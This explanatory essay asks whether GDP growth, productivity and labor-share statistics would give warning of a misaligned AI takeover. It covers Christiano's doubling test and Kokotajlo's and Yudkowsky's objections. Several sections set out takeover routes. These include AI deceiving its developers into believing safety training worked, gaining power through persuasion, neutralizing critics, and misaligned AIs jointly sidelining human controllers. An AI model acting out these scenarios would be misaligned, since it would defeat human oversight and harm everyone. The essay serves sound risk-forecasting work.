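# GDP growth, productivity and labor share as late warning signs of dangerous AI

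## What the statistics measure and what they would have to warn of

Governments and economists track an economy partly through gross domestic product (GDP), productivity and the labor share, which are among its main statistics. Over roughly the past decade, people who forecast advanced AI have also used growth figures to gauge its progress, because software able to do most human work ought to make output grow much faster, and statistical offices already measure growth. Some forecasters also expect these figures to give warning of danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. They are concerned in particular with a takeover, in which such AI gains lasting control against human wishes. If AI has to transform the economy before it can take over, a watchful government would see growth rise first. Otherwise, the national accounts could still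 look ordinary when it becomes too late to stop a misaligned AI. Which case is more likely depends largely on when these events happen and on the delays involved.

### The aggregates

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. Final goods and services exclude whatever firms use up in making other things. In an invented country whose whole economy is bread, a farm sells wheat to a mill for $30 million, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $50 million, and the bakery sells bread to households for $100 million. GDP is $100 million, the value of the bread. Adding up each firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms gives the same total ($30 million + $20 million + $50 million), which is why GDP is also called value added. Gross world product (GWP) is the combined GDP of all countries.

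Suppose people in the bread country work 2 million hours a year. Labor productivity, or output per hour, is then $50. If wages across the three firms come to $60 million, the labor share is 60 percent. The other 40 percent, the capital share, goes to the owners of the fields, the mill and the ovens.

The next year the country bakes 3 percent more bread at unchanged prices, with the same hours of work and 5 percent more machinery. Labor productivity has risen 3 percent, but the extra machinery explains part of that. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Economists usually weight each input by its share of income, so the machinery accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points, and TFP has grown by 1 percent. In one of its models, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines output as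 Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α), where L is labor, K is capital, α is the weight on labor and A is TFP. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it from output and the inputs. If total wages also rise 3 percent, the labor share stays at 60 percent, and if they stay at $60 million, it falls to 58.3 percent.

These totals capture only some of what AI does. If the bakery pays a monthly fee for an AI system that schedules its ovens, the fee is a production cost, and GDP rises only if the bakery makes more or better bread. If the same system became skilled at deceiving the people who run it, that skill would not add to any of the figures.

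Actual productivity statistics cover less of the economy than the textbook measures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), its US business-sector measure excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households, and covers about 77 percent of GDP. The headline series also excludes farms, and its output per hour has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947. The agency's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the same rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Ordinary growth is therefore near 2 percent a year, but quarterly rates vary widely. In the business sector, the annualized rate was −1.0 percent at the start of 2025 and 5.2 percent two quarters later. To serve as a warning, a change in productivity growth would have to be distinguishable from such swings.

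### Growth rates and doubling times

Output that grows at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 3 percent a year, that takes about 23 years, and at 30 percent it takes 2.6 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

Small changes in the rate of productivity growth matter a good deal to living standards. Syverson (2026) considers a lasting rise in annual US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, which after ten years would leave output per hour about 7 percent higher than the slower rate would have. Economists would rightly call that a large gain, but it is far smaller than what AI forecasters mean by explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the institute Epoch AI, define explosive growth as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any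 earlier year. They compare with the earlier peak so that a mere recovery from a crash doesn't qualify.

### How growth became a yardstick for AI

The usual term for AI on this scale is "transformative AI". It first meant AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, a vivid definition but one that makes the change hard to date. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it numerically as software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. That would raise annual growth from about 2.8 percent to about 32 percent. Cotra wanted a definition that captured the stakes without having to settle whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it would have feelings, but conceded that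 it was not concrete about what the software would be.

In Cotra's written definition, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the tenfold acceleration is what the software would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Transformative AI in this sense could therefore exist while GDP still grew at 3 percent, because nobody had yet put it to work. Other forecasters dated their predictions to the first year in which GWP doubles, which Kokotajlo thinks is a much worse choice. GWP actually doubles in a year only after all the delays between invention and use, so somebody could consistently expect transformative AI in 2035 and the first one-year doubling in 2045.

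Zach Stein-Perlman's *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* shows that the delays make even the original definition hard to apply. If the AI of 2025 would need ten years to bring about an industrial revolution and the AI of 2026 only one, the 2026 systems would set off the transition. But the 2025 systems were already capable of it, so it is unclear which of the two the definition covers.

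Economists have since proposed a lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define transformative AI by TFP growth at least three to five times its historical rate. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. Its main measure is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson also considered timing takeoff by how long GDP growth takes to go from 5 to 30 percent a year. Davidson granted that this would be easy to measure, but noted that AI capabilities might rise sharply while bottlenecks kept the effect on GDP small or very late.

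### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that anyone who hopes to prevent a takeover should care about the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This may come years before AI visibly takes charge, so a warning that comes before the visible takeover can still be too late. Kokotajlo borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to climate change, whose effects are so delayed that the time for action can be over long before the damage arrives.

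Kokotajlo gives three examples, and they would look quite different in the national accounts:

- A company has a superhuman AI under lock and key. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the risk. The conquest might take years, but the outcome is already fixed. Growth could be entirely normal.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Growth would probably be rising here, and people would see it. The trouble is that the thing they see is also the reason they cannot act.
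- AI is still mediocre at most things but very good at persuasion, and public debate has decayed to the point where governments can no longer take the risk seriously. Hardly any of this would register in GDP.

Giving the point of no return a single date is a simplification. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose their influence over several years, and may already have begun to lose it. Stein-Perlman similarly objects that the ability to reduce risk may have no sharp threshold. The simplification matters less for judging a statistic than it might seem. If people lose their influence gradually between 2030 and 2034, a signal in 2032 comes too late for some remedies but in time for others, and is worth less than the same signal in 2029. A more serious problem is that nobody may recognize the point of no return as it passes. Agencies will therefore never publish lead times, which can be calculated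 only in scenarios where someone stipulates the dates.

### Lead time

A growth statistic can give warning only after three things have happened. AI must become able to do work that would raise output; call that the capability date. People must then put it to use widely enough to change output, which takes the deployment lag. Finally, statisticians must collect and publish figures in which the change stands out from ordinary noise, which takes the measurement lag. So:

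readable date = capability date + deployment lag + measurement lag

lead time = point of no return − readable date

Both lags are significant. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, which is close to the deployment lag. He gives a 25 percent chance that it is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. The measurement lag is shorter, but it can grow. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* reports that a 43-day government shutdown delayed US productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months.

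Suppose, using invented dates, that AI becomes able to do most office work in January 2030. Firms take three years to adopt it widely enough to raise output, and the faster growth takes another six months to show clearly in the statistics, which brings us to July 2033. Suppose also that no AI could escape human control until machines ran much of industry, and that the point of no return therefore comes in January 2036. The statistics would then give two and a half years of warning.

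Another scenario keeps all of those invented dates except the last. In January 2031 a misaligned system inside one company convinces its developers that their safety method worked, and after that nobody can undo the mistake. The lead time is now minus two and a half years. Throughout 2031 and 2032 the published growth rate would look ordinary and be accurate. Better statistics would not help much, because the signal would come two years late even with no measurement lag.

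The second case follows a scenario in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where Kokotajlo makes a more general argument about timing. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI capabilities, but possibly of different capabilities, and each effect has its own delay. Writing the point of no return as the date of the dangerous capability plus the delay before the damage becomes irreversible gives:

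lead time = (date of dangerous capability − date of economic capability) + (delay to point of no return − deployment lag − measurement lag)

The two invented lags above add up to three and a half years. Growth gives warning only if AI gains the dangerous skills more than three and a half years after the profitable ones, or if a takeover, once possible, is slow enough to make up the difference. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to arrive together needs to argue that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar. That seems right, but it shows only that the two events could be loosely linked and leaves open which comes first.

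A positive lead time also has to be long enough to act on. Two months' notice would leave a legislature with no time to pass a law.

The main positions differ over whether growth would pick up before or after it is too late to act, and over whether growth is the right thing to watch at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the economy progressively. His proposed test of such a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. Kokotajlo sees a good chance that the point of no return comes years before growth picks up, but allows that it could come at the same time or years after. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the starkest version, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".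 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another possibility, that AI progress accelerates inside the laboratories before much deployment, in which case the signs to watch would be inside the companies. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu expect AI to give GDP only a modest boost. If they are right, the growth figures might never give a clear signal, whatever the risk. Some people also see a falling labor share as part of the danger as well as a sign of it, because workers whom the economy no longer needs lose some of their influence over how it is run.

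## The case that growth will accelerate before AI can take over

In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano starts from the fact that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly less intelligent one. He expects the weaker AI to bring growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the stronger AI would, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated.

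The argument depends mostly on the second claim, because if a weaker AI came first but was useless, the world would still look ordinary. If both claims hold, AI that can double world output in a year comes after AI that can raise it by perhaps 50 percent. Christiano thought the gap between the two would probably last years rather than months or decades. The same reasoning applies to conflict. Whoever had the best AI would face opponents with systems almost as good, and so would lack a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

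Christiano chose world output as his measure because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. In terms of the lead-time formula above, he claimed that the dangerous capabilities are largely the same as the profitable ones, and that people put weaker versions to work before the strongest ones exist. He did not claim that an AI needs a booming economy to seize power.

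In a "slow takeoff", AI has large effects before it becomes superintelligent, that is, far better than people at almost everything. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests that AI will have little effect for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how people could use these early effects as a warning. They could test how AI systems slightly below human level behave and get governments involved. The drawback is that many firms and states would be acting at once, and no single actor could steer the outcome.

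### Why weaker AI should already be useful

Christiano thought human evolution was the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees have brains much like human ones but almost no technology, so a modest change in brains seems to have produced an enormous change in power. If AI developed in the same way, the last system before the dangerous one would have little practical use, and growth figures would give no warning.

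His answer is that evolution selected chimps for surviving and breeding, not for science or toolmaking, and an ability that nothing selects for can lie almost unused until a small change brings it out. AI developers do select for usefulness. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, somebody has probably made it already, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but most companies don't make that mistake. Yudkowsky replies that chimps are of little use because they lack general intelligence, which AI might also acquire in one step.

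Christiano's answer weakens the analogy, but it also raises a problem for using growth as a warning. In the same essay, he observes that features of a technology that nobody is optimizing change rapidly all the time. Developers optimize AI for what customers want, such as working code, and presumably not for deceiving its overseers. By Christiano's reasoning, a skill like deception could therefore jump even though usefulness should rise smoothly.

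Christiano answers several other objections in the same way. AI that is very good at improving itself might quickly outpace everyone, but before it exists there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself. Powerful AI might be much quicker to deploy than today's systems, which firms have to fit to each task, but AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate amount of time to deploy. He thinks history mostly supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Physicists had strong reasons to expect a sudden jump with nuclear weapons, and he had not found comparable reasons to expect one with AI.

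### The doubling test

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He added that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one.

The research group AI Impacts took "before" to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. A looser reading would make the test far too easy to pass, because the four-year interval could include most of the explosive year.

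AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) asks whether a fast takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented. The group took estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date it checked how long output had taken to double, and whether output had ever previously doubled in four times as long or less. It found two apparent exceptions:

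- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The data here are so sparse that AI Impacts had to extrapolate. At the growth rate just before this period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The three centuries after 1300 are nearly a third case. Output doubled in those centuries and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

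This record mildly supports Christiano's view. The industrial revolution and everything since pass his test, but the older of the two exceptions roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. So of the two revolutions in the original definition of transformative AI, the industrial one was a slow takeoff and the agricultural one was probably fast. Estimates of world output in 10,000 BC are also unreliable, so the check mainly shows that a fast takeoff would be rare and provides little evidence about how likely one is with AI.

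### An economy in which AI output triples every year

Even some people who expect AI itself to progress gradually object to Christiano's prediction. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total GDP until it is nearly as large as the rest. GDP could then jump even though technology advanced slowly.

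Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that

total output = human output + AI output

If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from about 100 percent of human output to 300 percent. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, which nearly doubles the total. Human output also grows during those years, so the total more than doubles. Takeoff is therefore slow by his test.

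The table shows this calculation with human output growing 3 percent a year, then repeats it with AI output quadrupling every year. For both economies, the last row is the year output doubles.

| Year begins | AI output as a share of human output, if it triples yearly | World growth that year, AI output tripling | World growth that year, AI output quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years before | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
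| 5 years before | 0.5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 4 years before | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 years before | 4.0% | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| 2 years before | 11.8% | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| 1 year before | 34.3% | 53.3% | 36.9% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 101.5% | 102.0% |

If AI output triples each year, total output rises 122 percent over the four years before the doubling year. If AI output quadruples each year, total output rises only 68 percent, so the one-year doubling comes before a four-year doubling and takeoff counts as fast. AI that quadruples its output can double the total in a year once it reaches half of human output, rather than all of it as with tripling, and four years earlier it was producing almost nothing. The dividing line in this model is AI growth of about 3.2-fold a year, close to Christiano's rough figure of three.

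His companion prediction, that output will double over eight years before it first doubles over two, does worse. In the economy where AI output triples each year, total output grows only about 44 percent in the eight years before the first two-year doubling begins. The eight-year doubling would come first only if AI output grew less than about 1.9-fold a year. This matters because an eight-year doubling would be a much earlier warning sign.

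The table also suggests that the line between slow and fast matters less than it sounds. Suppose growth above 10 percent is enough to convince people that something extraordinary is happening. The first year of such growth ends two years before the doubling year begins in the tripling economy, and one year before in the quadrupling economy. The difference between passing and failing the test is therefore about a year of notice, and delays in publishing the figures would shorten the notice in both cases.

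The objection is still partly right. Five years before the doubling year, AI output in the slow case has already been tripling annually, but it equals only half a percent of human output, and world growth of 3.9 percent could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. Whether two years' notice is enough, or is notice at all, depends on when in this sequence AI becomes able to take over, which the model does not determine.

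### What pushes the other way

When Christiano wrote this reply, he believed the economic output of general AI systems was more than tripling each year. If that pace had lasted, the bare model would have predicted a takeoff near the boundary or on the fast side of it. His case for a slow takeoff therefore rests on factors the model omits.

He puts complementarity first. People and AI are complements to the extent that they produce more together than they would separately. For example, an AI might draft a contract in seconds and a lawyer fix the clause it got wrong. Complementarity slows the takeoff in two ways. It makes weak AI more valuable, so growth comes earlier, and later the scarcity of human work holds back very strong AI.

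A small amount of complementarity between human and AI output can raise growth substantially. Suppose the formula above gains a joint term equal to half the square root of the product of human and AI output. This term would add a quarter to the total if human and AI output were equal. In the quadrupling economy, it raises growth over the four years before the first one-year doubling from 68 percent to just over 100 percent, barely enough to turn a fast takeoff into a slow one.

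Christiano gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of complementarity, horizon length, would be enough for a clearly slow takeoff. Horizon length is the length of task an AI can complete on its own. If AI can handle an hour's work but not a month's, people still have to plan the month. He admits there are plausible arguments for low complementarity, because a firm that fully automates a process no longer has to wait for its human staff. One participant in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* thinks this advantage is so large that complementarity can be ignored in practice, but says they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

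Limited capital also slows AI progress. Research needs computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers, and the supply of these will grow more slowly than the supply of AI labor, so doubling the number of researchers will not double the amount of research. Researchers also get in one another's way, so twice as many can't do the same work twice as fast. Christiano does not think any one of these effects guarantees a slow takeoff, but each raises the rate of AI progress needed for a fast one.

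AI progress may also slow because investment can't keep growing as fast. Part of the recent pace comes from rapid increases in spending on AI, and companies that already spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars will find it hard to keep multiplying their spending.

He also lists reasons to expect the opposite. Extra AI systems add little to the economy now but should eventually add at least as much as extra workers do, so the value of AI could accelerate just before AI becomes transformative. Also, most AI systems might work on AI research instead of selling services to the rest of the economy.

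That last possibility affects how one measures output. Christiano expects some reasonable measures to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much value they assign to AI research. He imagines alien accountants who look at Earth and price each activity by its future returns. They would assign a high value to AI research long before it produced those returns, and he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by their measure. No government publishes this measure, which is the one most favorable to his prediction. National accounts use market prices, and Christiano doubts that payments to AI companies could reach a large fraction of GDP before AI becomes transformative.

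He changed his forecast accordingly. When he wrote *Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff by the doubling test, and in the later reply he gave 40 to 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was now on worlds close to the boundary, such as the quadrupling economy in the table. He put less than 10 percent on a truly abrupt jump, and that estimate had been falling. He had therefore moved toward expecting a shorter warning, while thinking it less likely that there would be none.

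### The argument in 2026

Christiano's recent statements are much more urgent. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warns that AI systems may soon be able to do all of AI research, perhaps within several months, perhaps only after several years. This could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years.

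Two months later he sounded more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the world Christiano describes is very close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing.

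However, growth's value as a warning depends heavily on timing. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year, and current growth is far below that. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, no four-year doubling could come before it. Output might then double within a year, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Or the need to build factories and win permits might slow growth, so that output doubled over four years first and over one year only later. That would count as a slow takeoff, even though the growth came after the dangerous AI. On Christiano's current numbers, there is a substantial chance of a takeoff that counts as slow under his test but in which growth gives no advance warning.

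Other people still expect AI to produce extraordinary growth. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect several predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests roughly 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, suggests 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. Even at 15 percent, output takes about five years to double, so growth in Amodei's range would not meet Christiano's four-year condition. Moll and Imas themselves expect about 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, even though they agree that an explosion in capabilities is already happening.

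People who expect gradual change can mean different things by it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not especially worried about AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) very early, but expect it to transform the physical world very late. Cotra calls this a belief in slow takeoff, which is accurate if takeoff means the time from powerful AI to large effects. Christiano predicted in 2018 that the large effects would come before the most powerful AI, and only his version makes growth an early warning.

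In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel takes a position closer to Christiano's original one, arguing that real general intelligence would spread through firms quickly. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, whereas a firm could run another copy of an AI it had already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. At the time, AI developers' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low, which Patel took to mean that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers. If that inference is sound, weak economic effects are evidence of weak AI. They are weaker evidence about a system that its developers keep for their own research, because outside firms can't buy it.

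Patel has since shortened the forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel predicts that AI that improves AI will lead to superintelligence by 2030. Patel still thinks that current models' poor learning abilities limit what they can do at work. The two beliefs are compatible, but they leave only a few years for weaker AI to raise output before superintelligence arrives.

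Davidson's later model leaves similarly little time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress is continuous, but the whole transition would fit inside one of Christiano's four-year intervals. Even if AI were deployed instantly, a government would have to notice and act during that transition.

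A commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a 2025 post about a sudden takeoff from some future type of system, points out that many of Christiano's 2018 arguments would apply equally well to AI not based on language models. Presumably, a new type of AI would also have clumsy early versions, and people would try to make money from them.

Growth is most likely to give useful warning if AI develops slowly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That would leave more than a decade in which weaker systems could change the economy. But Erdil also gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts that chance above 50 percent.

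## The case that a takeover could come before growth accelerates

Taking control of the world may be a smaller task than raising world output. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) centers on this possibility. He thought other causes of very fast growth, such as space mining or fusion power, were unlikely to matter within twenty years, so growth would take off only some time after AI became good enough to drive it. He compared predicting AI from growth trends to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

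He was answering people who used economic growth to judge when transformative AI might arrive. Some had told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8 percent a year by 2025. Others said that transformative AI had to be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding visibly to output. Both inferences assume that growth would take years to rise through moderate rates to very high ones.

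Growth and the point of no return have separate delays, but that doesn't establish which comes first. Kokotajlo therefore needs specific ways the point of no return could come first, and he offers about ten.

### Ways to gain power without a boom

Several of these scenarios depend on AI becoming good at politics or war before it can do most of the work in an economy. Forecasters have previously misjudged which skills would be hard for AI, and Kokotajlo thinks they may do so again. Political skill could also have effects sooner than economic skill, because speeding up the whole economy requires firms to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and compete with incumbents that have already paid for theirs. By comparison, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo admits that many wars last longer, but he suspects that politics moves faster than war.

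High running costs could also let an AI take over before it accelerates growth. Kokotajlo imagines a very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. That is $365 million a year, which a government or a large company could afford for one exceptional adviser. To compete with office workers who cost $100,000 a year each, the same AI would have to do the work of 3,650 people or become 3,650 times cheaper. Even if running costs fell tenfold every year, that price drop would take about three and a half years. Christiano would presumably answer that rival factions could hire advisers almost as good, but that helps only if some of the advisers are loyal to their employers. Kokotajlo points out that misaligned AIs with different goals would still share an interest in sidelining the people who want to control them, and that European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

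If an AI's position improves with time, it may only need to neutralize the people who might stop it, without governing anything. In 2020, Kokotajlo described these people as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The AI could neutralize them by persuading decision-makers that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already. A company that dismissed the risk could do the same damage by using an obedient AI to win the argument. This part of the case is now dated, because the people an AI would have to outmaneuver are no longer only bloggers. In his September 2026 statement on joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano warned of a catastrophic loss of control.

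Three more routes have little to do with persuasion:

- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research to themselves, as in a cold war. Growth could then be accelerating but isn't, because ordinary firms can't buy the technology.
- Destroying civilization may be easier than enriching it. When Kokotajlo wrote, he counted dozens of actors who could cause an existential catastrophe and none who could speed up world growth. Most such catastrophes would not be takeovers, since an AI that could not yet maintain itself would perish too, but growth would give no warning of them either.
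- AI tools for research might improve one another very quickly. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and each takes three years to affect output. By the time the first one shows up in growth, developers have built six more, and any of them might be dangerous.

Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth accelerates. That is true, but the scenarios overlap a good deal, and somebody who expected growth first could write an equally long list of ways for AI to make money without gaining power. Kokotajlo's list shows that the danger could come first in a variety of plausible worlds, but not how probable those worlds are.

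He doesn't confidently claim more than that, and he grants in the essay that Christiano's scenarios are plausible too. In a later review of the essay, he wrote somewhat more firmly that the point of no return would probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lay in such cases. He also reported a conversation in which Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions appeared. If Christiano is right, the research-tools scenario above is much less convincing, because the three-year delay disappears.

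### Whether the relevant skills arrive together

In an aside, Kokotajlo sketches an argument that growth is a poor guide to danger whether or not the skills that matter for power and growth arrive together. If they do, AI goes quickly from being unimportant to being good at everything, and growth accelerates only after it is too late. If they arrive separately, the skills that endanger people could come before or after those that enrich them.

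The argument omits a case that Christiano would consider the most likely, in which AI gradually gets better at strategy, sales, engineering and deception at the same time. Rising output would then be a fairly good sign that AI's dangerous abilities were growing too. Kokotajlo does describe a middle stage in which AI can do everything, but only badly and at great expense. He seems to assume that this stage would be short, or at least would add little to output, but those are the points in dispute.

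A weaker form of Kokotajlo's argument holds even if dangerous and profitable capabilities arrive on the same date, because the delays that follow can differ. The lead time is then the delay before the point of no return, minus the deployment and measurement lags. Growth gives warning only if a takeover takes longer than changing the economy and publishing the figures, and he expects it to be faster.

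The other half of the argument is that the skills might arrive separately, in which case growth might come years too late or years early. A signal that sometimes comes long before the danger is annoying, but it is much better than one that comes afterward. Kokotajlo describes scenarios in which the doubling test misleads in each direction. He shows that the timing would be unreliable, but not that late warnings would be more common than early ones.

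### The European conquests

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as evidence that power can change hands before growth picks up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and had ports and forts all along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet on the estimates he used, world output in 1700 seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution conventionally begins in 1760, and world growth rose strongly only around 1850. He argues that nobody in the year 1000 could have known which culture would come to dominate the world, but that by 1700 it was fairly clear and other peoples could do little to change it.

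On this reading, a point of no return came at least 150 years before the boom. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, 150 years would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years, and the equivalent of the conquests would still be over before growth took off.

A commenter on the essay objected that Europe was already growing remarkably fast by 1700, citing population figures mostly from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical economic statistics. Population is a reasonable stand-in for output in a period when living standards changed little.

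| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

These rates were high for their time, though they look tiny today. Growth of 0.14 percent a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have made the world's population about 4,000 times larger, whereas the usual rough estimates suggest it grew by a factor of about 50. So Britain's growth rate was already unusually high before 1500, and it nearly tripled over the next two centuries.

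Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He still thought that 1700 was about the first time an observer of the world figures would have noticed a new kind of growth, and that the point of no return had passed by then. The commenter replied with a hypothetical case on a shorter timeline, in which US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Observers agree that growth has changed for good only at the end of the seven years, though life has become plainly strange in the meantime. The commenter would not find that surprising, and doubted whether the two of them disagreed. Kokotajlo concluded that the history supported his view less than he had thought.

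Kokotajlo may have conceded slightly too much to the objection. Britain fits it well, but Spain, which conquered Mexico, grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than in the five centuries before. An observer who watched the leading countries' growth would have had some warning about Britain and almost none about Spain. Still, the analogy is weak evidence. Kokotajlo wondered what the historical equivalent of an alignment failure would be. And visible armies and fleets carried out the conquests, whereas several of his AI scenarios are dangerous because nothing visible happens.

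### Why output might stay on trend until the end

Yudkowsky also expects no warning from growth, but for different reasons. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, much of his argument concerned regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. He also argued that governments could greatly raise world output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but do neither. He expected them to stop AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most have nothing to do with language.

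On this view, moderately clever AI changes output very little because the law blocks most of what it could improve. AI clever enough to get around governments could change output enormously, but it would also be clever enough to be dangerous. In Yudkowsky's example, a company has an AI that is about to end the world. The same technology could drive a car perfectly well, but everyone dies a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

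Yudkowsky also rejects the inference that if a slightly worse AI comes first, it will have nearly as much effect as the better one. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. He also gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to 0.999 new ones on average, practically none remain after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, only 0.2 percent more, there are about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a threshold like this, so a mediocre self-improver might precede a superb one by a month or even an hour.

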